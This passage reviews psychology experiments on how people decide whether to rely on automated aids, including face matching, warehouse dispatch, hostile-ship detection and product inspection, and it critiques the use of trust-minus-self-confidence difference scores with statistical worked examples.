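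Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. Anyone who accepted every answer from the system would have scored 95%, so the average person made 3.5 errors, compared with the system's 2. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier face-matching studies and reports none in which people with an AI aid were more accurate than the aid itself.

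Most participants trusted the system more than themselves. The average ratings were 7.5 for trust and 5.9 for self-confidence, and at least half of the participants (80 or more people) had a relative trust of +1 or more. Under the switching rule, they should have accepted every answer, but only eight people in the whole sample did. This is strong evidence against the switching rule as a description of how people use advice, although the rule may still suit a pump controller, which is either on or off.

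After the first 40 pairs, participants estimated their own accuracy at 64% on average, 18 points too low. They put the system's accuracy at 88%, although they had just heard it was 95%. They therefore believed the system was 24 points better than they were, when the real gap was 13, so overconfidence does not explain why the average person overruled the system too often. They expected to score only 81.5% with its help, less than they thought it would score alone.

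Self-confidence was a poor guide to which participants were more skilled. It correlated at 0.09 with accuracy on the first 40 pairs, and at 0.12 when participants gave the rating before starting, and neither correlation was significant. A confident participant who overruled the system was therefore not much more likely than anyone else to be good at the task.

### Improvement as a sign of reliance

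Carragher and colleagues did not use the share of answers that people accepted as their main outcome. They used improvement, as a percentage of the improvement possible:

improvement = 100 × (correct with the system − correct alone) / errors alone

Someone who went from 26 correct answers out of 40 to 33 improved by 50%, as did someone who went from 36 to 38. The measure magnifies small gains and losses by skilled people. A fall from 38 to 36 counts as −100%, and the lowest value on this measure was −300%. Carragher and colleagues used rank correlations, which limit the influence of such extremes. They left out three people who had made no errors alone and so could not improve.

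Improvement is only an indirect sign of reliance, because people improve both by accepting the system's answers when it is right and by rejecting them when it is wrong. Improvement scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points for someone who ignored the system and was right 85% of the time on average. This noise weakens every correlation with improvement.

The two pairs on which the system was wrong give more direct evidence, because following it there lowered accuracy. Without the system's answers, people who said they trusted it averaged 1.55 of the two pairs right, and people who said they didn't trust it averaged 1.57. When the wrong answers were on screen, the averages fell to 1.06 and 1.33. People who trusted the system seemed to rely on it more, including when it was wrong.

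Kokje and colleagues told 94 people that a system's accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown, when it was really about 93% in every case. When the system's answer was right, people did worse if they had been told it was 70% accurate than if they had been told 95%. The lower figure also reduced the harm from wrong answers. Both effects suggest that people followed the system less because they had a lower opinion of it, which a correlation between ratings and improvement cannot establish.

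Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded reliance directly. Their 129 participants first judged each pair of faces alone and labelled their answer "guess", "probably" or "definitely". They then saw the answer of a system that was 92.3% accurate and could change their own. When the system was right, people switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs they had labelled "guess" and 7% of those they had labelled "definitely". These figures understate reliance because they include pairs on which the person already agreed with the system. The published counts imply that, when they disagreed with the system, people switched roughly 64% to 73% of the time after a "guess" and 24% to 31% of the time after a "definitely".

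A single rating of self-confidence misses such differences, but they may explain why people with high relative trust still overrule a system. These people may do so on the pairs where they feel sure. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, overruling the system on those pairs was usually a mistake, since people's definite answers were right only 74% of the time.

### Why the difference predicts better than either rating

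In Carragher and colleagues' data, improvement correlated with trust at 0.18, with self-confidence at −0.17, and with relative trust at 0.32 (95% confidence interval about 0.17 to 0.45). Relative trust therefore explained about 10% of the variance in people's improvement ranks, while each rating alone explained about 3%.

The increase looks like evidence that people compare the system with themselves. But it follows from the other published figures by arithmetic. Let *r*_T and *r*_C be the correlations of trust and self-confidence with improvement, *s*_T and *s*_C their standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between the two ratings. The correlation of their difference with improvement is:

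*r*_D = (*r*_T*s*_T − *r*_C*s*_C) / √(*s*_T² + *s*_C² − 2*r s*_T*s*_C)

The standard deviations were 1.8 for trust and 1.9 for self-confidence, and the two ratings correlated at 0.29. The numerator is 0.18 × 1.8 + 0.17 × 1.9, or 0.65, and the denominator is √(3.24 + 3.61 − 1.98), or 2.21. Dividing them gives about 0.29, slightly below the reported 0.32, because the formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

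The difference does better partly because it combines two predictors. If trust and self-confidence had been unrelated, the difference would still have correlated with improvement at about 0.25. The rest of the gain comes from the positive correlation between the ratings. Some people choose high numbers for everything, and subtraction cancels this habit. A trust rating of 8 is more informative if the same person rates their self-confidence at 4 than if they rate it at 8. If the two ratings had correlated at 0.6, the difference would have correlated with improvement at 0.39.

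The same arithmetic shows how well trust should predict improvement by itself if the comparison hypothesis is right. Suppose that trust matters only through its difference from self-confidence, and that the two ratings vary equally. Trust then correlates with the difference at √((1 − *r*)/2), and with improvement at:

√((1 − 0.29)/2) × 0.32 = 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.19

The observed correlation for trust was 0.18. For self-confidence, the predicted correlation was −0.19 and the observed one was −0.17. The hypothesis therefore predicts a weak correlation for trust alone in this experiment.

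Leaving out self-confidence makes trust look like a weaker influence than it is, but only moderately so. The average correlation of 0.15 between trust and use in Patton and Wickens's review therefore does not imply a strong effect of relative trust. With the same correlation between the two ratings, a correlation of 0.15 for trust implies one of only 0.25 for relative trust. If relative trust correlated with use at 0.60, trust alone would correlate with use at about 0.36. That figure would fall to 0.15 only if trust and self-confidence correlated with each other at almost 0.9.

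### Measurement error in a difference

For more than half a century, psychologists have warned against subtracting one score from another. Cronbach and Furby (1970) wrote mainly about the gain between two tests in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, but extended their argument to any difference between two variables. One concern is reliability, the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than error. A difference contains the errors of both ratings, but subtraction removes much of the real variance they share.

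Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the standard formula for two scores that vary equally. With *R*_T and *R*_C as the reliabilities of trust and self-confidence, it is:

reliability of the difference = (*R*_T + *R*_C − 2*r*) / (2 − 2*r*)

If the trust and self-confidence ratings each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.29, their difference has a reliability of (1.6 − 0.58)/(2 − 0.58), or 0.72. If they correlate at 0.6, the reliability falls to 0.50, so half of the variance in relative trust would be measurement error.

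Measurement error probably had only a modest effect in the face-matching study. At a reliability of 0.72, error in relative trust would have reduced a correlation of 0.38 to the 0.32 that Carragher and colleagues found. Mohiyeddini acknowledges that differences can be reliable enough when both scores are reliable and people truly differ in the gap between them. Differences are least reliable when a test is given twice within a short time, because the two scores are then almost the same. Trust in a machine and confidence in oneself overlap much less.

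Cronbach and Furby also describe a case in which the standard formula underestimates the reliability of a difference. People who give two ratings in one sitting may make the same error in both, for instance because they are in a generous mood, and subtraction removes that shared error. The numerator should then use the correlation between ratings from separate occasions, while the denominator keeps the correlation from the same sitting. If the correlation were 0.19 on separate days and 0.29 on the same day, the reliability of relative trust would be (1.6 − 0.38)/(2 − 0.58), or 0.86, which is higher than the reliability of either rating.

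Professional standards for testing require researchers who interpret a difference between two scores to report its reliability, as Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) note in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*. This is hard when a study measures trust and self-confidence with one question each. Researchers would have to ask each question again to see how much the answers vary by chance, and by then trust itself may have changed.

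### Equal and opposite weights

Better questions would reduce measurement error but leave another problem. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, objects that a difference imposes a particular relation between the two scores and the outcome. Using relative trust to predict improvement means fitting:

improvement = *b*₀ + *b*(*T* − *C*) = *b*₀ + *bT* − *bC*

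Subtracting self-confidence (*C*) from trust (*T*) assumes that one more point of trust has exactly the same effect as one less point of self-confidence. Cronbach and Furby saw little reason to assume this in advance. They preferred to estimate the weight from the data, which here means using *T* − *aC* and estimating *a*.

The assumption can produce false support for a theory. *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) gives an example from research on job satisfaction. Many studies used experience minus expectation as the predictor and found that people were more satisfied when their experience of a job exceeded their expectations. When later researchers entered experience and expectation as separate predictors, satisfaction depended on experience, regardless of what people had expected.

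The comparison hypothesis could gain false support in the same way. Suppose that only trust affects reliance, with a correlation of 0.30, and that trust and self-confidence correlate at 0.29. Relative trust would still correlate with reliance at about 0.18, even if nobody compared their trust with their self-confidence. A significant correlation between relative trust and reliance is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis by itself.

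Edwards's remedy is to enter both ratings separately:

improvement = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*C* + error

Researchers can then test whether *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal in size and opposite in sign. Alternatively, they can test whether this equation explains significantly more variance than the one with the difference. If it does, they should reject the difference. If it does not, the difference is tenable, provided that the equation predicts the outcome at all and that curved terms add nothing. (Patton later fitted separate weights in a warehouse task.)

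Carragher and colleagues' published correlations are enough for an approximate version of this test. The table gives each rating's weight for three outcomes. The weight is how many standard deviations the outcome changes when that rating rises by one standard deviation and the other rating stays the same.

| Outcome | Correlation with trust | Correlation with self-confidence | Correlation with relative trust | Weight of trust | Weight of self-confidence |
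|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible improvement | 0.18 | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Change in accuracy, in points | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Accuracy with the system | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | −0.23 |

For predicting the share of possible improvement, the weights on trust and self-confidence are almost exactly equal and opposite, and *a* would be about 0.9. Adding self-confidence to trust significantly raises the variance explained, from 3.2% to 8.6%. Forcing the weights to be equal and opposite then lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Such constraints can make far more difference. In Edwards's data on actual and desired features of jobs, relaxing them nearly tripled the variance explained in job satisfaction, on average.

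This is better support for the comparison hypothesis than the correlation of 0.32, because the data could have contradicted it. But with 157 people the test is not sensitive. The results are also compatible with weights of 0.34 and −0.15, which would make trust more than twice as important as self-confidence. The weights for the other two outcomes differ more in size, though not significantly.

Exact equality may also be too strict a requirement, since people could compare the machine with themselves and still give one rating more weight. *Enhanced versus simply positive*, a paper on people who overrate themselves, handles a similar problem by setting conditions on the two separate weights. These conditions distinguish the effect of a gap between self-view and reality from the effect of a positive self-view alone. For trust, the main requirement would be that the two ratings have opposite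 effects, as they do in the table.

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler objected in 2021 that this method misleads when the data include a suppressor, a variable that hides part of another's effect. The face-matching data have this pattern, because each rating has a larger weight than expected from its simple correlation with improvement. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues reply in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression analysis* that suppression does not affect whether the method works.

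The test of equal and opposite weights also shows whether a difference loses anything by ignoring the level of the ratings. The equation with separate weights can be rewritten as:

improvement = *b*₀ + ½(*b*₁ − *b*₂)(*T* − *C*) + ½(*b*₁ + *b*₂)(*T* + *C*) + error

If the weights are equal and opposite, the last term before the error is zero and the level has no effect. In the face-matching study, the correlation between the sum of the two ratings and improvement was almost exactly zero. But in Williams and colleagues' penguin game, both the level and the gap seemed to matter.

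### Asking people to compare

Researchers could avoid subtraction by asking people directly whether they are better than the machine. Edwards argues that this only makes respondents do the subtraction themselves, and he also doubts that people subtract at all. In data on 13 job features, respondents had rated how much of each feature they had, how much they wanted, and the gap between the two. If they had subtracted, the two amounts should have predicted the reported gap almost perfectly, with equal and opposite weights. The weights fitted this pattern for only 5 features, and the two amounts explained a median of 28% of the variance in the reported gap.

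A direct question may therefore measure something other than relative trust. This could be an advantage for testing the comparison hypothesis, which concerns the comparison people make themselves, not one a researcher calculates. Carragher and colleagues asked such a question before the second set of pairs. The 25 people who thought they were better than the system were not significantly more accurate than the others when working alone. With the system's help, they achieved a median of 22% of the possible improvement, compared with 60% for everyone else.

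## Choosing automation in warehouse and ship-detection tasks

The face-matching participants always saw the system's answer and could only decide whether to follow it, whereas operators in the original plant chose whether to switch a controller on at all. Patton studied this kind of choice again in three experiments, which produced usable data from about 140, 50 and 86 people, compared with 18 in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment.

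Patton also wanted to resolve a conflict between earlier findings on task difficulty. When an aid is always present, people usually follow it more as the task gets harder. But in Riley's computer game, a harder task did not make people more likely to switch the automation on. Patton was wary of Riley's result because Riley had varied many things at once, and a 1995 study by Harris and colleagues that agreed with it had only 10 participants. Under the comparison hypothesis, a harder task should increase use only if it lowers self-confidence more than it lowers trust.

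### Dispatching trucks

For the first experiment, Patton recruited 155 students to do two warehouse jobs at once. On one side of the screen, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and the student then had three seconds to click a button to dispatch it. On the other side, the student had four seconds to match a four-letter package code to one of four options. The automation helped only with the trucks. It showed the word "DISPATCH" in large red letters when it classified a truck as full, but the student still had to click the button. In every 15 trucks, the alert missed one full truck and gave one false alarm, which made it 86% reliable.

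Only the package codes varied in difficulty. In the hard version, the wrong options looked like the right one, and all contained letters such as O, Q and C. At each level of difficulty, students worked one block with the alert and one without it, in either order. They then chose whether to have the alert for another whole block, and afterwards rated from 1 to 10 their trust in the alert and their self-confidence with the trucks.

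The harder codes reduced accuracy on the packages from 93% to 81%, and on the trucks from 63% to 57%. The share of students who chose the alert did not differ significantly, at 60% with the hard codes and 55% with the easy ones. The published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +14 percentage points for this difference, so the result does not rule out an effect of difficulty. The comparison hypothesis also predicts this result, because neither trust nor self-confidence in dispatching trucks differed significantly between the two versions, despite the drop in accuracy.

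Patton then grouped the students by whether they chose the alert twice, once or never. Self-confidence was highest among those who never chose it and lowest among those who chose it both times. Trust was lower among those who never chose it, but did not differ between the other two groups. Those who never chose the alert had much more self-confidence than trust, and this gap was smaller in both other groups.

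These results support the comparison hypothesis as a tendency but fit the switching rule poorly, because the average student rated their self-confidence about one point above their trust. If the gap between the ratings was normally distributed with the spread Patton reports, about two thirds of the students had more self-confidence than trust, so under that rule only about a third should have chosen the alert.

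Students who had first worked manually chose the alert 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had started with it. Patton had expected the opposite, reasoning that people prefer what they know. Relative trust cannot explain the difference, since it averaged −1.00 in one group and −1.03 in the other, although both earlier studies of order had found differences in the ratings. Patton suggests that students who had struggled without the alert noticed more clearly how much it helped.

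Inertia is a simpler explanation. Students chose straight after the second block, so those who started manually had just been using the alert and only had to keep it, while the others had to turn it back on. Operators in the plant experiments also tended to stay in the mode they were already using. The warehouse design cannot separate the two explanations, because everyone who began with one mode ended with the other.

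### Finding the hostile ship

Patton's second experiment varied the difficulty of the automated task itself, whereas in the warehouse the automation did not help with the part of the work that got harder. Fifty people recruited online each steered a ship around a screen among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its moves. The rest patrolled in rectangles or headed for the participant's starting point. All the ships sometimes moved at random, so a participant had to make several moves and watch which ship responded. After 6 to 35 moves, the participant named the hostile ship and its behaviour, and learned only whether the answer was right.

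The aid used two machine learning models, one trained to recognise hunting and the other shadowing. It outlined a suspicious ship in yellow when it was at least 50% confident and in red when it was at least 75% confident. By the end of a trial, it had highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships and 62% of the time with 20, though it sometimes highlighted innocent ships too.

Participants did 16 trials by hand and 16 with the aid. Each of the last 8 trials began with the aid off, and participants had to decide by their sixth move whether to switch it on.

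| Other ships | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Trials on which people chose the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 39% | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 63% |

The aid raised accuracy at all four levels, from an average of 26% to 43%, so by the accuracy benchmark people should have switched it on every time. They switched it on in about 57% of trials. Patton gives an overall figure of 67%, which does not fit the figures for the four levels. At these accuracies, leaving the aid off in the other 43% of trials would add about 7 errors per 100 trials.

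Participants may have found it hard to see this benefit. Thirteen of the 50 did worse with the aid than without it. Even if the aid had helped everyone equally, about seven or eight people would have done worse with it by chance, because each person had only 16 trials of each kind. How often people chose the aid was unrelated to their accuracy by hand (a correlation of 0.007) and only weakly related to how much they gained from it (0.20).

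Participants used the automation steadily more as the number of ships increased, but the difference across the four levels was not significant. Patton then compared only the easiest and hardest levels and found a significant difference (*p* = .03). Because the four levels form six possible pairs, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise the *p*-value to .18. The third experiment gives better evidence on this question.

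Participants rated their trust and self-confidence only once, at the end. Use of the aid had a correlation of 0.25 with trust, −0.08 with self-confidence and 0.27 with relative trust (trust minus self-confidence). Patton counts this as a replication of the earlier findings, but the confidence interval for relative trust runs from about −0.01 to 0.51, and its correlation with use was barely higher than that of trust alone. Some people with high trust and low self-confidence never switched the aid on.

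People chose the automation a little under 60% of the time in both tasks, although average relative trust was about +0.6 in the ship-detection task and −1 in the warehouse task. If people switched to automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, they should have used the ship-detection aid much more than the warehouse alert.

Switching an aid on is also a different behaviour from following its advice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a similar aid for this task was always present, and people often followed its advice. Many people who leave an aid off might follow it if it were already on the screen.

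### Two, 15 or 28 ships

Patton designed the third experiment to change how difficult the task seemed without changing how difficult it was. A grey square looks darker next to a white one, and Patton expected a similar contrast to make 15 ships seem harder to people who had just dealt with 2 than to people who had just dealt with 28. Patton recruited 90 people online and excluded four who made little effort. The rest did blocks of five trials by hand, then with the aid, and then with a free choice between the two on each trial.

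The manipulation of perceived difficulty failed. People who had started with 2 ships rated the difficulty of 15 ships at 3.97 out of 5, and those who had started with 28 rated it at 4.15. The difference was not significant and was in the wrong direction, as it had been in a pilot study with 30 people. The experiment cannot show whether perceived difficulty by itself causes people to use automation, although it does show what happens when the real difficulty changes a great deal.

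| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Percentage points above chance | 50 | 52 | 48 |
| Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence (1 to 5) | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the automation rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships and barely changed after that. Perceived difficulty also rose mainly between 2 and 15 ships, while the share of correct answers, which participants could follow through a running score, fell mainly over that range. With 2 ships and two possible behaviours, a random guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 3% for 15 ships. Allowing for guesses, participants did about equally well at all three levels, but this would have been hard to work out during the task.

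Average relative trust rose along with use, from −0.11 with 2 ships to +0.91 with 15 and +1.18 with 28. Most of the increase came from falling self-confidence. A logit curve drawn through the first two conditions crosses 50% use at a relative trust of almost exactly zero, as the hypothesis predicts, and gives 84% use for the third. But with only three conditions, anything else that changed between 2 and 15 ships and then levelled off would fit equally well. The curve also fails for the second experiment, which used the same task and aid, predicting 70% use when the actual figure was 57%.

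### Does subtracting help?

The correlations between people's ratings and their use of the aid test the hypothesis differently, because they concern which people used the aid as well as when they used it.

| | Trust | Self-confidence | Relative trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| 2 ships | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 15 ships | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 28 ships | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.28 |

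With 2 ships, relative trust was almost unrelated to use (0.05, or 0.12 in Patton's text, which fits the other published figures better). People who trusted the aid more used it slightly less, and so did people who were more confident in themselves, so subtracting one rating from the other largely cancelled both relations. Patton infers that something else determines use when a task is easy. This may be right, but the difference between the figures for 2 and 28 ships could easily be due to chance, because they come from separate groups of 41 and 45 people.

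Across all choices, relative trust explained about 10% of the variance in use, self-confidence alone about 8%, and trust alone between 1% and 2%. Assuming normal distributions, a person with above-average relative trust would have about a 60% chance of being an above-average user, and a person with below-average self-confidence would have a 59% chance. Relative trust was thus clearly better than trust alone as a predictor, but barely better than self-confidence alone. Patton concludes that researchers have concentrated too much on trust. The second experiment is a reason for caution about that conclusion, because trust accounted for nearly all of the predictive power there and self-confidence for hardly any.

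About 90% of the variance remained unexplained. Some of this is probably measurement error, as self-confidence was measured with a single question and each block had only five choices. Patton also suggests that people's roles matter. A driver may switch on a self-driving system to eat breakfast, even if they trust their own driving more. People in the ship task, by contrast, had nothing else to do with the time the aid saved.

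Patton also fitted separate weights for trust and self-confidence, as Edwards recommends. Because use is a yes-or-no choice, the model was a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a person uses the aid:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + 0.39*T* − 0.53*C* + terms for perceived workload and difficulty

For someone with a 60% chance of using the aid, one more point of trust (*T*) raises the chance to 69%, and one more point of self-confidence (*C*) lowers it to 47%. Perceived workload and difficulty had no significant effect.

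The weights for trust and self-confidence have opposite signs, as the comparison hypothesis requires. The self-confidence weight is larger in magnitude, but only by 0.14, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.23 if the two estimates are independent. The data are therefore compatible with equal and opposite weights.

When Patton added the product of trust and self-confidence to the model, the product had a significant weight of −0.40, so trust had less effect on people with more self-confidence. This also counts against simple subtraction, under which an extra point of trust should have the same effect at every level of self-confidence. The difference between trust and self-confidence therefore fails Edwards's condition that product terms like this one add nothing.

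Trust was no longer a significant predictor once Patton included the number of ships in the model. Self-confidence still had a weight of −0.45, and each extra ship added 0.06. People both trusted the aid slightly more and used it more when there were more ships, so the number of ships accounted for some of the apparent effect of trust. In the second experiment, the aid highlighted the hostile ship less often as ships were added, so greater accuracy does not explain the extra trust.

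These weights suggest that difficulty affects use mostly in ways that the ratings do not capture. Going from 2 ships to 28 adds 26 × 0.06, or 1.56, to the log-odds. Self-confidence fell by 1.14 points between the two conditions, which adds 1.14 × 0.45, or 0.51. In the model, the number of ships accounts for about three times as much of the rise in use as the loss of self-confidence does. This fits poorly with Patton's suggestion that people use automation more on harder tasks because of how they see themselves and the machine. Self-confidence may account for a larger share than the model shows, however, because error in a single rating reduces its weight and shifts some of its effect to the number of ships.

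### Asking who is better

In the third experiment, as an alternative to subtracting self-confidence from trust, Patton also asked participants directly whether the automation was better at the task and whether they were. Use of the automation correlated at 0.17 with agreement that the automation was better, and at −0.25 with agreement that the participant was better. A score combining the two answers correlated with use at 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variance, compared with 10% for relative trust.

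If people decide whether to use automation by comparing their trust in it with their self-confidence, the direct questions should have predicted use best, because they come closest to measuring that comparison. They may have done worse because people can think a machine is better on average without counting on it in the next trial, and the trust questions ask whether they count on it in that trial. The self-efficacy question did not help predict use either. It correlated with use at −0.21 and with the self-confidence rating at 0.89, so it was nearly interchangeable with that rating.

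### Ratings given after the choice

In all three experiments, people rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so the ratings may partly reflect the choice. A student who had turned down the alert might report high self-confidence to justify the decision. The problem is smaller than in the plant experiments, because everyone had worked both with and without the automation before the first choice.

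Patton's description of relative trust as a "driving force" behind use is still too strong. People in the first and third experiments chose more than once, so their data could be used to test whether their ratings after one choice predicted a change in the next.

The significance of the weaker correlations is also doubtful. In the third experiment, the *p*-value of .04 for trust is consistent with treating about 260 ratings, three from each person, as independent. With 86 independent ratings, a correlation of 0.12 would be far from significant.

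### Perceived difficulty and training

Patton's CHAT Lab at North Carolina State University has continued to study how perceived difficulty affects simple on/off decisions, such as when to use a GPS or ChatGPT. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) examines the idea that people make poor decisions about automation because they misjudge how difficult a task is. The students in the warehouse task fit this description, as they did not notice that harder codes made them worse at dispatching trucks. In the ship-detection task, people noticed the large increase from 2 to 15 and used the aid much more.

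In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people who classified shapes were also more likely to ask for automated help when the task was difficult, and the help influenced them more, so unreliable automation could make their performance worse. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators followed more prompts to use automation when they reported a higher workload. Leaving it on for longer improved their scores but did not reduce the workload they felt. People who switch automation on to reduce their workload may therefore feel no relief, even when it improves their performance.

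*Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) draws on research showing that people tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. If they judge themselves against machines in the same way, they will hand over hard tasks more readily than easy ones, whether or not the machine is better at them.

Training may be a more practical way to improve these decisions than correcting people's ratings. *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) describes such training for a ship-detection task. Participants first had to watch the ships for a long time and use the aid heavily. When they could then decide for themselves, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but performed better than they had without the aid. Patton and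 colleagues see short training like this as promising for people who want to keep making these decisions themselves. But the comparison with unaided trials does not separate the effect of the training from that of the aid, which had already raised accuracy in the dissertation without such training.

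## A quality-control task in which the comparison did not predict reliance

When Patton's participants chose whether to switch on an aid for finding hostile ships, self-confidence predicted their choices better than trust did. Wiczorek and Meyer, whose aid was always on, found no relation between self-confidence and use of the aid. Their student participants also followed an aid that they trusted less than themselves and that performed worse than they did. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that their results did not support the comparison hypothesis, and suggested that people treat an aid as a teammate.

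### The task and its measures

Eighty students at Tel Aviv University inspected products from an imaginary factory. Each product was a picture of vertical bars, and half of the products were faulty. Faulty and intact products had bars of different average lengths, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could sort the products perfectly. Students gained 10 points for each correct decision and lost 10 for each wrong one, and every point was a ticket in a cash lottery.

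Students first worked alone, for 60 practice trials and 60 that counted, and then rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. Next they practised with an aid for 80 trials, rated their trust in it on a similar scale, and used it for a main block of 200 trials. One second after each picture appeared, the aid showed either a red bar marked "Sort out" or a green bar marked "Pass". It was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. During practice, all students were told whether each decision was right. Outside practice, only half of each group got this feedback.

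Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person or machine tells a signal, here a faulty product, from noise, here an intact one. It is calculated from the hit rate (the share of faulty products sorted out) and the false alarm rate (the share of intact products sorted out):

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who rejects half of the faulty products and half of the intact ones has a sensitivity of zero. If both kinds of error are equally common, a sensitivity of 1.05 corresponds to 70% correct decisions, 1.79 to 81%, and 2.6 to 90%.

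Compliance and reliance are used here in the narrow sense they have in alarm research, where compliance means following a red bar and reliance means following a green one. Wiczorek and Meyer measured both through the student's cut-off, which is how faulty a product has to look before the student rejects it. They measured compliance as how far a red bar lowered the cut-off from its level when the student worked alone, and reliance as how far a green bar raised it from that level. Both measures are zero for a student who ignores the aid.

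### Too little use of one aid and some use of the other

Students working alone had an average sensitivity of 1.79, well below the better aid's 2.6 and well above the worse aid's 1.05. By the accuracy benchmark, they should have copied the better aid and ignored the worse one.

Without feedback, students with the better aid reached 2.0, which was not significantly better than working alone. With feedback they reached 2.48, less than they would have achieved by copying every cue. Students with the worse aid fell to about 1.6 with or without feedback, significantly worse than when they worked alone.

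The better aid's advantage may have been hard to notice. If students judged the products independently of the aid, they would have disagreed with it about 20 times during practice, and the aid would have been right about 13 of those times. Feedback in the main block would have shown them about 50 more disagreements. But difficulty noticing the difference does not explain the results with the worse aid. Students given feedback in the main block would have seen about 75 disagreements, with the aid wrong in two thirds of them, yet they followed it no less than students without feedback did.

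*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* mentions a threshold of 70% to 75% reliability, below which an aid may do more harm than good. The worse aid was at the bottom of that range. But no fixed threshold can suit everyone, because a person who is right 60% of the time would gain by copying an aid that is right 70% of the time.

### Choosing one source or combining two

Wiczorek and Meyer reasoned that students should have ignored the worse aid because it could not improve their sensitivity. This is true only if people must choose between their own judgement and the aid's. People who combine the two can benefit even from a less accurate aid, provided that it does not make the same mistakes they do.

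Suppose that the person and the aid each give every product a score for how faulty it looks. Each score has a standard deviation of 1, and its average is higher for faulty products than for intact ones by the scorer's sensitivity, *d*_H for the human and *d*_A for the aid. If their errors are independent, the best method is to multiply each score by its scorer's sensitivity and add the results. The combined score is then higher for faulty products by *d*_H² + *d*_A² on average, and has a standard deviation of √(*d*_H² + *d*_A²). Dividing the first by the second gives the combined sensitivity:

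combined d′ = √(*d*_H² + *d*_A²)

For a student with the worse aid, this is √(1.79² + 1.05²), or about 2.08, so some use of a weaker aid is not necessarily a mistake.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use the same formula but point out that an aid with only two possible answers cannot reach this bound. A red bar shows that the aid's score was above its cut-off but not by how much, so the student cannot give more weight to a clear case than to a borderline one. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the later study *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives an exact formula for the best use of such a cue, which puts the limit at about 1.98 with the worse aid and 2.83 with the better one.

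Ideal use of the worse aid would have raised accuracy from about 81% to 84%, or about 5 more correct decisions in 200. Meyer and Kuchar found that combining a person with an aid helps most when they are about equally good. They also caution that people and aids often work from related information, which reduces the benefit. If the worse aid's information was only a noisier version of the students' information, the students would have been right to ignore it.

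If the errors are independent, the ideal shift in cut-off after a cue that is right with probability *p* is:

ideal shift = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *d*_H

This comes to 1.23 for the better aid and 0.47 for the worse one. The table lists these shifts beside the recorded ones. The last column shows the sensitivity that the recorded shifts would have produced if students had judged the products as well as they did alone.

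| Aid | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Ideal shift | Sensitivity achieved | Sensitivity expected from the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 2.48 | 2.83 |
| Better | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Worse | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.61 | 1.98 |
| Worse | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 1.97 |

On average, students gave the worse aid about the right weight, yet did worse with it than they had alone. Overweighting the aid probably does not explain this, because even a shift twice the ideal size would have left them no worse off than without it. Perhaps they looked at the products less carefully when they had the aid, or their errors and the aid's were not independent.

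Students may also have followed the aid on the wrong products, whereas an ideal user follows it mainly when unsure. A student who copied a random quarter of the worse aid's cues, and otherwise worked alone, would have had a sensitivity of about 1.6 and an apparent cut-off shift of about 0.4 in each direction, close to the recorded averages. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that considering advice is counterproductive for people who cannot tell when they or the aid are likely to be wrong, and that such people would do better to accept all of it or none of it.

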